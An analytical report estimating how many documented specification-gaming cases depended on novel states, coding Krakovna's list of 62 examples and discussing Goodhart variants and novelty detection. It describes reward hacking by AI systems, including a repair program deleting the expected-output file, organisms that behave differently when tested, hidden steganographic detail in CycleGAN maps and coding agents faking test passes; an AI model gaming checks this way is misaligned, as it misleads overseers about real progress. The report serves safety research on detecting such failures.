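# What share of documented specification gaming involved novel states

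## What is specification gaming, and why ask whether the states were new?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies a classmate's homework and so gets the right answers without learning the material. Researchers have documented similar behaviour in artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including game-playing programs, simulated robots and language models. Those cases leave open whether the failures mostly occur in situations that nobody had tested or in ordinary situations that the scoring got wrong. The answer affects how much protection a program that flags anything unfamiliar would provide.

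Many of the older cases come from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program called an agent acts by trial and error, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. A state is the condition of the agent and its surroundings at one moment. In a racing game, that means the position and speed of every boat; for a program that writes software, it includes the files on the disk and the output of the last command. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "optimisation" to mean a search that produces a series of policies and tends towards those with higher reward, though it may not reach the best one.

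Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they reward something they can measure, called a proxy reward. The true reward is what they care about. Reward hacking is specification gaming that exploits a reward, a test or some other scoring mechanism. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two uses of the term. In the first, training reinforces behaviour that the reward function overrates. In the second, a model cheats on a task it has been given in words, for instance by overwriting the tests meant to check its code, and it may do this even if no faulty reward taught it to. Both fit the definition of specification gaming, but novelty is easier to discuss in the first case, because a training run provides obvious past experience to compare a state with and a one-off task doesn't.

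### The boat race

Most later discussions of specification gaming repeat an example from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress along the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect how well the player raced.

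The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its score was on average 20 per cent higher than human players achieved, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way.

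Nothing had gone wrong with the learning. The agent was good at getting points, and the points were a poor measure of racing.

### Why errors might lie where nobody looked

One simple argument for expecting exploits to cluster in unfamiliar states starts with how people choose proxies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that designers usually imagine some distribution of behaviour and write a reward that captures their goal under that distribution. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed, which is reasonable when people drive as they normally do, because higher speeds then go with shorter commutes.

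Laidlaw and colleagues use the term "base policy" for the behaviour taken as normal. They compared proxy and true reward in traffic control, pandemic mitigation, blood glucose regulation and the training of a language model on human feedback. In all four, the two rewards were correlated under the base policy. When the researchers optimised the proxy alone, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the base policy's.

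An optimiser searches more widely than the designer did, and its search favours options whose value has been overestimated. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Goodhart's Curse* gives a numerical example. Five actions are each worth $10, and estimates of their value are off by about $2. Five others are each worth minus $20, and their estimates are off by about $100. None of the estimates is biased, yet choosing the action with the highest estimate will probably mean choosing a bad one (about nine times in ten, if the errors are normally distributed), because only the badly measured actions can get very high estimates. A stronger optimiser considers more options and so has more chances to find such an error. If designers have measured value well in the states they know and poorly everywhere else, the search should keep ending up in states they don't know.

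Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this kind of failure extremal. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) It occurs when selecting for a high score pushes the system into a region where the relationship between score and goal no longer holds. They compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can tolerate, an error that can't be predicted from readings on calmer days.

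One real case just like this comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which learned agents control the units of one army in small battles within the game StarCraft II. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such anecdotes, includes an account from Jakob Foerster, who worked on the benchmark. In early experiments, rewards were rising and the team thought training was going to plan. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the learned policy had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently for them.

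If most specification gaming were like that, a novelty detector would be a strong safeguard. Such a program flags inputs, states or behaviour unlike some body of past experience, so nobody has to know what is wrong with the score or foresee the exploit. A detector built on ordinary battles would have had a good chance of flagging an army that left the field, while Foerster's team saw no sign of trouble in the reward curve. Yudkowsky discusses a related precaution, keeping a system close to examples that people have already approved, but he warns that a strong enough optimiser may find the flaws in any definition of "close".

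### Why they might lie in plain sight

The rival picture needs no unexplored territory. The score is wrong on ordinary states, and the optimiser only has to visit them more often.

The StarCraft benchmark provides another example. Its designers rewarded agents for damage to enemy units, counting both hit points and shield points. The Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields that grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, another of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents would leave a Protoss unit alive, let its shield recover and then damage it again, over and over. Damaged and recovering shields are both ordinary sights in StarCraft, but the designers misjudged the value of damaging the same shield repeatedly.

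A little arithmetic shows how the two pictures relate. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, μ(s, a), which is how often the policy visits state s and takes action a there, expressed as a probability distribution that gives later steps less weight. The policy's overall score under a reward R is then

J = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Write P for the proxy reward and R for the true one, and the amount by which the proxy flatters a policy is

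Σ μ(s, a) · [P(s, a) − R(s, a)].

With a fixed reward function, training changes μ but not the bracket. The total can grow because μ rises from zero at some state where the bracket is large, as in the first picture. It can also grow because μ rises at a state that the base policy already visited fairly often and where the proxy reward was always too high. The formula doesn't imply that either is more likely.

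For the same reason, the result about broken correlations supports the first picture less than it may seem to. A correlation is an average over everything the base policy does. Unless it is perfect, some familiar states can have inflated scores, and a policy that moves towards those states can break the correlation without discovering new ones. Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest version of this regressional Goodhart. The proxy equals the goal plus random noise in every state, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. They consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

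Skalse and colleagues give a simple example of specification gaming, in which a robot cleans a house with three rooms. Suppose the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each but rewards only the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. Rewarding every room can also fail. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the reward is 1 for each, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 and is worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 and is worth 3. Every state in the example is an ordinary house with some clean rooms.

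Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable when some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other. They prove that, when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, the only unhackable pairs are those in which both rewards rank all policies the same way or one reward gives every policy the same expected total. The proof doesn't depend on whether a state has been seen before. It also doesn't show how often a real training run will find the harmful change, so it can't be used to determine which picture is more common in practice.

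A recent and fairly mild case from a large language model fits the rival picture closely. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins by OpenAI's models to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without either word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The problem was how often goblins appeared. One goblin in a metaphor is not strange, so a detector that examined answers one at a time would probably have let nearly all of them through.

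*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), states that strong optimisation pushes a policy into regions that the scorer's training data barely covered, where the proxy breaks down. It also describes the amplification of surface features, such as length or agreement with the user, as the most common form of reward hacking. Both can be true, since an answer may become so long or so flattering that it no longer resembles anything in the training data. But the survey doesn't give a count to support that ranking, and answering this report's question requires one.

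### What an answer has to rest on

There appears to be no published figure for the share, and the boat race shows one difficulty in estimating it. Dharna and colleagues class the boat's circling as an exploit that stays within the intended mechanics of the environment. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* treats it as an extremal failure, in which a reward is extrapolated beyond the domain its designers had in mind. Both readings are sensible. Boats normally hit targets in CoastRunners, and the targets normally reappear, but one would not expect a person trying to win to spend a whole race circling a lagoon. Whether the agent reached a new state depends on whether one looks at a single moment or the whole run, and on what one compares it with.

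Existing classifications sort cases by properties other than whether the state was new. Dharna and colleagues divide theirs by whether the agent exploited the objective or a weakness in the environment, and they concede that the category can depend on how the problem is fixed. When StarCraft agents left the field, the researchers fixed the problem by changing the environment. Had they added a penalty to the reward instead, the case would have been classed as exploiting the objective. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of 3,632 exploit runs by AI agents, gives counts by strategy, and one run can fall into several categories. It lists 2,243 hollow implementations, which pass the tests with no real logic in them, and 1,071 instances of faked output, but neither label shows whether the state was familiar.

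The share also depends on the unit of counting. A thousand runs that use the same trick count as one entry in a collection of anecdotes but a thousand in a benchmark, so the two could give very different shares from the same facts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how evaluations of language models fail, advises against pooling the distinct mechanisms of reward hacking into one rate, and that advice applies equally to a share.

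That leaves four kinds of evidence, each with its own unit. Public lists of examples count stories that somebody thought worth sharing. Benchmarks of coding agents count runs under conditions that the experimenters chose; the first stage of *Terminal Wrench*, for instance, told the agents to look for ways past the checker. Reports from AI developers and outside evaluators describe what those organisations found in training, testing and use, and published. In experiments on reward models, which are learned scorers usually trained on human judgements, a researcher can vary how far an input lies from the training data and measure where the score goes wrong. For the other three kinds, somebody usually has to read each case and decide what would have counted as familiar.

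## New compared with what?

A state is new only in comparison with other states, so somebody has to choose a record of past states and decide how far a state must lie from everything in it. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, turned this into a formula. Let E be the record of states so far, D a measure of how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and δ a threshold. A state w is novel if

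min D(e, w) > δ,

where the minimum runs over every state e in E. In other words, even the closest match in the record is too different. Each choice of E, D and δ gives a different theory of novelty, and any task allows infinitely many of them.

D and δ determine how small a difference makes a state new. Nearly every moment of every boat race is new if D compares the boat's position to the last decimal place, but hardly any moment is if D only measures whether the boat is near a target. Boult and colleagues work through CartPole, a standard simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They count a change in gravity as novel, but not a change in the pole's starting position. An agent they had built for one strength of gravity balanced the pole equally well under a range of others, so a new state doesn't always cause a failure.

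Whether a state counts as novel also depends on which features D compares. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a garden in which an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. The agent can put a bucket over its head, which makes all the plants look watered to it. Because well-watered tomatoes are a familiar sight, this state counts as novel only if D includes the unfamiliar bucket on the agent's head.

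*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) defines novelty more narrowly, as a permanent change, after training, in what an agent observes or in how its environment works. CoastRunners never changed in that way, so the boat race contained no novelty by this definition.

### The boat race against four reference sets

The record E is the reference set. For specification gaming, E could be at least four things: what the designers tested, what the base policy visits, a reward model's training data, or the exploits observers had already recorded.

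*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) compares new states with those the designers tested. In its main example, an imaginary engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can, and she tests it on grass and dirt. The robot then meets lava. Alice's terrain classifier returns a meaningless label for lava, which makes the reward there arbitrary, and the robot may drive into it. A reward that penalised lava and one that ignored it would have produced the same behaviour in all of Alice's tests, so the tests give no evidence about which she wanted. In another example, some cells look like grass to one sensor and like the target to another, so each reading is familiar but the combination is new.

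The boat's circling was new by this standard, because Clark and Amodei had expected the score to reflect racing. But almost every surprising exploit would count as new, because designers who had seen it in testing would normally have fixed the reward. The share would therefore be close to 100 per cent and would mostly measure how thoroughly designers test.

Using a base policy as the baseline means judging novelty against actual behaviour rather than what anyone foresaw. For CoastRunners, the natural choice is human play, and OpenAI notes that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. Compared with human play, single moments of the exploit look familiar, but the run as a whole looks new.

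Leike and colleagues rebuilt the race on a small grid, which removes most of the doubt about whether any single moment was new. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. A boat that steps back and forth over one arrow tile makes no progress but earns as much as a boat that sails round the track. A boat doing laps also passes through both cells of that loop. It just never steps backwards, which is an ordinary move on the grid.

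Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave this grid to language models. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, on the visible reward, and all four settled on the back-and-forth loop. At the two largest sizes the visible reward reached about 22, while a hidden measure of progress round the track ended near 0 out of a possible 50 or so. (The evidence from untrained models is less clean. GPT-5-mini fell into the same loop, but its average hidden score, 12.66, was higher than its visible one, 9.43.)

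The trained models found the loop immediately and never tried completing laps. The exploit was therefore part of their experience, and a novelty detector built on that experience would have flagged the first boat to complete laps instead. A base policy is a sensible standard of comparison only if it includes a person or program doing the task properly.

An agent's own experience has other drawbacks as a reference set. It grows during training, so the lagoon that the CoastRunners agent kept circling was no longer new to it by the end. It also differs between agents. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) objects that researchers can't compare two agents on the same novelty unless both have had identical experiences.

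A state can also be new compared with the reward model's training data, which is usually a labelled sample of behaviour from an earlier version of the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a reward model that generalises well within that sample should agree fairly closely with the true reward there, but this doesn't establish how it behaves elsewhere. This standard doesn't apply to the boat race in CoastRunners, where the game's own rules fixed the points and there was no reward model. If a reward model trained only on people finishing races had replaced the points, circling would have been new to it. Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's runs might have prevented the circling. That feedback would also have added circling to the training data.

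The boat's trick was already a known kind of exploit. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), shows the fault with simple arithmetic. Every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn (3 − 1) − 1 = 1 point. With no limit on the number of steps, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

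Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known "bugs" to bonuses of this kind. Without discounting, their remedy gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and sets the bonus to Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). These bonuses sum to zero around any closed loop. In Klassen's example, the step back now loses the 3 points that the step forward gained, so the agent loses 2 points overall on the round trip. The remedy changes the scoring without changing which states the agent can reach.

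Researchers have since used catalogues of exploits in experiments. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a dataset of about 750 coding problems with 26 exploit types. A trick missing from such a list would be a new exploit type, even if it involved only ordinary files and test results. An old trick can also work in a state that nobody has seen.

### New states and new frequencies

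The split between moments and runs in the boat race needs a more exact treatment, and the occupancy measure from the previous section provides one. For a policy π, the full definition that Laidlaw and colleagues give is

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ · Pr(state s and action a at step t),

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and the factor (1 − γ) makes all the values add up to 1. To compare an optimised policy with the base policy they use the chi-squared divergence,

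χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1,

where this sum runs over states and actions. It is zero when the two policies visit everything equally often. It grows quickly when the optimised policy spends much of its time where the base policy spent little.

Suppose a loop takes up 1 per cent of the base policy's time and 95 per cent of the optimised policy's. Treat everything outside the loop as a single lump, with 99 per cent of the base policy's time and 5 per cent of the optimised policy's. Then

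χ² = 0.95²/0.01 + 0.05²/0.99 − 1 = 90.25 + 0.0025 − 1 ≈ 89.

This divergence is very large, and splitting the groups into individual states could raise it but not lower it. Yet no state in the example is new, since the base policy already spent 1% of its time in the loop.

If the optimised policy spends 1 per cent of its time in a state that the base policy never visits, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. If the base policy does visit that state, but only one time in a million, the divergence is about 100. So constantly repeating an ordinary loop can produce almost the same number as occasional visits to a state the base policy almost never reaches. A large χ² shows that behaviour has changed a great deal, but not which of these two kinds of change has happened.

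Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem depends on this distinction. It gives a lower limit on how much an optimised policy improves the true reward, provided the policy never visits a state that the base policy doesn't. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, the theorem guarantees an improvement once the proxy score has risen by more than √((1 − r²)χ²) standard deviations. In the loop example, where the correlation is 0.8, that threshold is about 5.7 standard deviations, which is hard to reach. If the optimised policy visits a state the base policy never visits, the theorem gives no guarantee, however much the proxy score rises.

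Comparing actions alone can miss the change. In the simulation of blood glucose control, Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy whose insulin doses are close to the base policy's but slightly smaller on average, because the proxy reward penalises the cost of insulin. Over time, these small reductions push the patient's typical glucose level far outside the healthy range.

Whether a change in frequency counts as novelty depends on the definition. Boult and colleagues say that such a change can be novel, even if no new object appears, when the description of the world includes how probable things are. Counting these changes would make nearly every case of specification gaming novel, because any training that changes behaviour also changes how often states occur.

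### Which variants of Goodhart's law need extreme states?

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which selecting for a measure can make it diverge from the goal. Regressional failures come from noise, which is present in every state, so they don't require an unusual one. Extremal failures do require an unusual region, and they take two forms. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, people fit too simple a relationship to the cases they have seen. A straight line may fit the observed range well because the curve's higher-order terms are small there, and selection then moves to where those terms are large. In the second, a change of regime, the fitted relationship was right for the observed range, but the true relationship changes beyond some boundary.

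Causal failures occur when somebody acts on the system and changes how the measure relates to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. The altered grades need not be extreme, since a C changed to a B looks like any other B. But altering the record may never happen in normal work, so a causal failure can involve either familiar or unfamiliar states.

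Adversarial failures involve another party with goals of its own, and they can work through any of the other mechanisms. In the possibly untrue story behind the term "cobra effect", officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding the snakes. The officials received dead cobras, as they had expected, but their measure didn't cover the breeding, which was the unusual part.

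The mapping that puts the boat race under extremal failure attributes it to a change of regime. On this view, following the racetrack is only a local maximum of the score, and circling is the global maximum. The same mapping attributes harmful side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase that its reward ignores, to model insufficiency, and it classifies tampering with a reward or its inputs as causal failure.

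The mapping compares states with what the designers had in mind, so it doesn't establish that any single state was strange. "Extremal" describes the value of the measure. The boat's total was extreme, but it came from many ordinary hits, each worth the usual number of points. Counting every case labeled extremal as involving novel states would therefore exaggerate the novel share.

### When the reward was right

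The count should exclude goal misgeneralisation, a different kind of failure in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes this failure. In its main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert visits them correctly, and the agent learns that following the expert brings reward. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and collected negative reward, although it could observe that the reward was negative.

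The language model Gopher made a similar mistake without any further training. Shah and colleagues showed it ten examples of evaluating arithmetic expressions, each with two unknown variables whose values it had to request. When given an expression with no unknowns, it still asked a question such as "What's 6?" before answering.

One practical test, illustrated by the agent with the spheres, is to check what score the bad behaviour earned. That agent scored badly when it followed the anti-expert, so the reward function scored the behaviour correctly and the fault lay in what the agent had learned. The boat scored very well by circling the lagoon, and Alice's robot belongs in the same category because her reward failed to penalise driving into lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the lava case a negative side effect and keep "reward hacking" for cases like the boat race, but both behaviours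 satisfy the literal objective and defeat its purpose.

Goal misgeneralisation by definition involves a new situation, so each case added to a list of specification gaming would raise the novel share without adding evidence about where scores go wrong.

### A rule for coding cases

In the counts below, a case is *novel* if its score depends on a state that ordinary behaviour would practically never produce. It is *familiar* if all its states are ordinary and the fault lies in the scoring. Any other case is *undecided*.

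"Ordinary behaviour" means a competent attempt at the intended task, by a person or a program, before anyone optimises against the proxy. This is the base-policy standard with competence added as a requirement. Without that requirement, completing a lap would count as novel if the base model never completed one. Accounts of specification gaming rarely report how often each state is visited, so whoever reads a case has to judge whether ordinary behaviour "practically never" reaches the state.

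"Depends on" excludes strange events that didn't contribute to the gaming. The racing boat caught fire repeatedly, but the fires didn't earn it points. In StarCraft, the agents profited from leaving the area under their control because the built-in AI took over only outside it, so that case is novel. The bucket in the tomato garden is also novel, because a gardener has no reason to wear one and the dry plants would look dry without it. The StarCraft agents that let shields recover so they could damage them again are a familiar case, and so is the boat stepping back and forth on the grid.

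The traffic simulator from the previous section is an undecided case. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimised average speed, the autonomous cars blocked motorway on-ramps, which kept the traffic on the motorway moving freely while the cars behind them stood still. A car waiting on an on-ramp is ordinary, but people hardly ever stop there indefinitely. We can't tell from the description how much of the higher score came from short waits and how much came from queues that no human driver would cause.

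The rule applies to states one at a time, so repetition alone never makes a case novel. The loop with a divergence of 89 counts as familiar, although a program that monitored whole runs could easily detect it. So the share of novel cases under this rule is not the same as the share that some detector could catch.

CoastRunners narrowly counts as familiar. The agent scored by hitting targets as they reappeared, and the game awards points for those hits wherever they happen. Clark and Amodei don't report how often human players entered the lagoon. If almost none did, and the trick worked nowhere else on the course, the case would count as novel.

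## How do the cases on the best-known public list divide?

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps the best-known public list of specification gaming. She posted it in April 2018 with 30 examples gathered from earlier lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others. Anyone can submit an example through an online form. Krakovna decides whether it meets the definition or is only a surprising result, and she tidies some of the descriptions.

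One of her main sources was *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), in which Joel Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes from evolutionary computation. Evolutionary programs keep the best of a population of candidate solutions, make altered copies of them, and repeat. Dharna and colleagues, who later wrote a sequel, explain that researchers had mostly shared these stories informally before the 2018 paper.

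Krakovna and colleagues put the list at around 60 entries in April 2020, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) put it at more than 70. The summary in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database* gives a figure in the hundreds, which matches neither count. The coding below is based on a stored copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, with 62 entries. Most have a title, a one- or two-sentence description and a link to the original source. The entries date from 1983 to 2021 and are best read as history. Nearly all concern video games, simulated robots, or evolved creatures or circuits, and only one involves a language model.

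A later, adapted copy is titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, although it lists specification gaming. It omits two of the 62 entries and adds nine, for a total of 69. It also gives an intended goal for nearly every case, which helps with some of the doubtful ones.

Under the rule from the previous section, 24 of the 62 cases are novel, 22 are familiar and 16 are undecided. The novel share is therefore between 39 per cent, if all the undecided cases were familiar, and 65 per cent, if all were novel. The verdicts and groupings in this table are this report's own, not Krakovna's.

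| Verdict | What the cases have in common | Entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novel (24) | A software fault (16) | Aircraft landing; Ceiling; Evolved creatures: floor collisions; Evolved creatures: self-intersection; Half Cheetah spinning; Hide-and-seek; Impossible superposition; Montezuma's Revenge: room; Player disappearance; Qbert: million; Sonic; Strategy game beta testing; Superweapons; Tic-tac-toe memory bomb; Walking up walls; Wall sensor stack |
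| | A learned model that was wrong in unusual states (3) | Goal classifiers; Model-based planner; World Models |
| | Equipment working in an unplanned way (3) | Gripper; Logic gate; Oscillator |
| | Other (2) | CycleGAN steganography; Program repair: files |
| Familiar (22) | Repeating something that earns points (6) | Bicycle; Boat race; Overkill; Pinball nudging; Qbert: cliff; Soccer |
| | Stalling or dying (4) | Dying to teleport; Go pass; Road Runner; Tetris pass |
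| | A learned reward that was wrong in ordinary states (4) | Reward modeling: Hero, Montezuma, Pong, Private Eye |
| | A score or test that left something out (8) | Data order: mushrooms; Football; Indolent cannibals; Lego stacking; Line following robot; Playing dumb; Program repair: sorting; Roomba |
| Undecided (16) | An unusual body or movement (6) | Evolved creatures: falling; Evolved creatures: pole vaulting; Long legs; Minitaur; Pancake; Running gaits |
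| | A fault that ordinary behaviour may also trigger (3) | Evolved creatures: clapping; Evolved creatures: twitching; Montezuma's Revenge: key |
| | Other (7) | Block moving; Eurisko: authorship; Eurisko: fleet; Evolved creatures: suffocation; Robot hand; Text generator; Timing attack |

### Exploits that needed a new state

In 1998 Feldt evolved programs to land an aircraft in a simulator, with better scores for landings that put less force on the plane. Some programs applied forces too large for the simulator to store, which caused an overflow error. The simulator then calculated the forces as zero and gave a perfect score. No decent attempt at landing a plane would involve a force that large, so this case involved a novel state.

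In an equally clear case, a genetic algorithm, a common type of evolutionary program, was searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. It put all the atoms in the same place, an arrangement no chemist would propose, and the physics model broke down there.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2018) used an evolutionary algorithm to play the arcade game Qbert, and it found one exploit that involved a novel state and one that didn't. In the first, the game failed to move on to round two after the agent finished round one. The platforms began to blink and the agent gained close to a million points, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. This case is novel because ordinary play almost never leads there. In the second, the agent lured an opponent into following it off a cliff, which earned enough points for an extra life, and repeated this indefinitely. This case is familiar because luring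 that opponent over the edge is a standard tactic among human players.

A new state can also occur inside a learned model. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained an agent to play inside the imitation. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing and put out fireballs as they formed. These movements don't have those effects in the real game. Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers' explanation that such an agent usually fails because it visits states far from the imitation's training data, where the imitation is wrong.

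The evolved radio involved both a new state and a faulty score. Bird and Layzell (2002) wanted a circuit that produced a steady wave of 25,000 cycles per second, and they left out the capacitors that engineers would normally use for timing. They rewarded any output, then the right frequency, then steadiness. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit had no timer and was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using the tracks on its circuit board as an antenna. The score was faulty because it sampled the output for only two milliseconds, during which the radio signals looked stable. But the score was high only because the circuit had become a receiver, which an engineer building an oscillator would practically never make, so this is a novel case.

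CycleGAN is harder to classify. It learns to turn one type of picture into another and back again, and its score depends partly on how closely the result matches the original. Chu and colleagues (2017) used it to convert aerial photographs into street maps and back. A street map doesn't hold enough detail to rebuild a photograph, so CycleGAN learned to hide the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern. In one example, a white roof with black dots became a plain grey patch on the map, but the dots reappeared when CycleGAN turned the map back into a photograph.

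Such a map looks completely normal to a person. It counts as novel here because the score depended on the hidden pattern, which a map-maker doing the job properly would have no reason to include.

A difference in pixels isn't enough to make a state novel, though. Peter Whidden rewarded an agent playing Pokémon Red for every screen that had no close match in its record. Dharna and colleagues include his account, but Krakovna's list of 62 doesn't. The reward was the novelty formula from the previous section. The agent left the first room quickly, then stopped in the starting town near some animated water, flowers and people, whose movements kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for counting a screen as new. Any player walking through the town would see the same flowers, so the exploit relied on a familiar state.

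### Exploits made of ordinary states

Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, so they rewarded the height of the red block's underside, which is well above the table when the block is stacked. The arm turned the red block over instead. An upside-down block is not unusual in a task that involves picking blocks up and sometimes dropping them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the reward left out two conditions: the red block's top face should be above its bottom face, and its bottom face should line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions concern how to score a state, and specifying them requires no knowledge of a state that nobody had seen.

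The Roomba entry comes from a tweet by someone who connected a neural network to a robot vacuum cleaner. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back. These vacuum cleaners reverse whenever they run into something, so driving backwards and hitting a chair leg without triggering a sensor are both familiar.

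Two cases involving GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolving changes to them, also get opposite verdicts. Weimer (2013) describes how GenProg got a sorting program to pass its test by making it output an empty list. The test only checked that the output was in order, which is true of an empty list. This case is not novel, because programs often return empty lists, and a working sorter returns one whenever its input is empty. In the other case, the test compared the program's output with a file containing the correct output. GenProg deleted that file and made the program output nothing. This case is novel, even though the final output was also empty, because someone fixing a bug in good faith practically never deletes the answers.

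In some familiar cases, the test itself reveals the answer. Ellefsen and colleagues (2015) evolved neural networks to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, but presented the two kinds alternately. The networks learned the alternation and did not use the mushrooms' appearance. A classifier that relied on appearance would have received the same inputs in the same order.

Wilke and colleagues (2001) wanted to limit how fast some digital organisms replicated, so they measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment but continued outside it. The researchers then randomised the test's inputs so that organisms couldn't easily detect it. The organisms evolved to speed up their replication only some of the time, which got them through some of the tests. An organism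 that replicates slowly in the test looks exactly like one that has obeyed the limit, and its fast replication outside is what the test was meant to prevent.

Four more of the familiar cases come from experiments in which a learned model supplied the reward in a video game. The agents found actions that looked like the beginning of success. In Hero they fired shots that just missed a spider, and in Montezuma's Revenge they moved towards a key without picking it up. In Pong, an agent kept the ball bouncing back and forth, and in Private Eye it repeatedly looked left and right. The learned models scored near misses and long rallies wrongly, even though both beginners and experts produce them.

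### Cases that the descriptions can't settle

One entry comes from a 2018 bug report about a simulated robot arm that was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table but learned to move the table instead. If the simulator allows the table to move at all, an arm pressing on the block may well shift the table slightly while doing the task as intended, but that doesn't mean it would move the table far enough to deliver the block. The description doesn't say how far the table moved or how arms that did the task properly behaved.

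The robot hand is undecided for a different reason. Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated hand to grasp an object by showing people pairs of short video clips, all from a single camera, and asking which was closer to the goal. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers later added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The hand was in mid-air some way from the object, but it might also pass through that position when reaching normally. Whether it would do so often or almost never depends on where the camera was.

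Cases that exploit physics faults can also be undecided. Cheney and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots that sank into the floor between two time steps, before the simulator detected a collision, and the resulting repelling force gave them free energy. Walking well doesn't require being inside the floor, so that case is novel. In Karl Sims's experiments (1994), some creatures got free energy by clapping body parts together, and others swam unrealistically fast by twitching, which allowed simulator errors to accumulate. Limbs also knock together in normal movement, and a simulated swimmer probably causes small errors with every stroke. If those ordinary movements already gained a little speed from the simulator's errors, the creatures only had to repeat them, and the cases would be familiar.

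Sims also selected creatures for how fast their centre of mass moved horizontally, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Falling is ordinary for anything learning to walk, but it's unclear whether a very tall body is ordinary in a search that tries out bodies of all shapes. The same doubt applies to Krcah's jumping creatures (2008), which grew a long pole and flipped over, and to an agent from 2018 that gave itself extremely long legs and fell forwards to the goal. The long-legged agent repeated a trick that Sims had recorded 24 years earlier, so it wasn't a new type of exploit, whether or not its states were novel.

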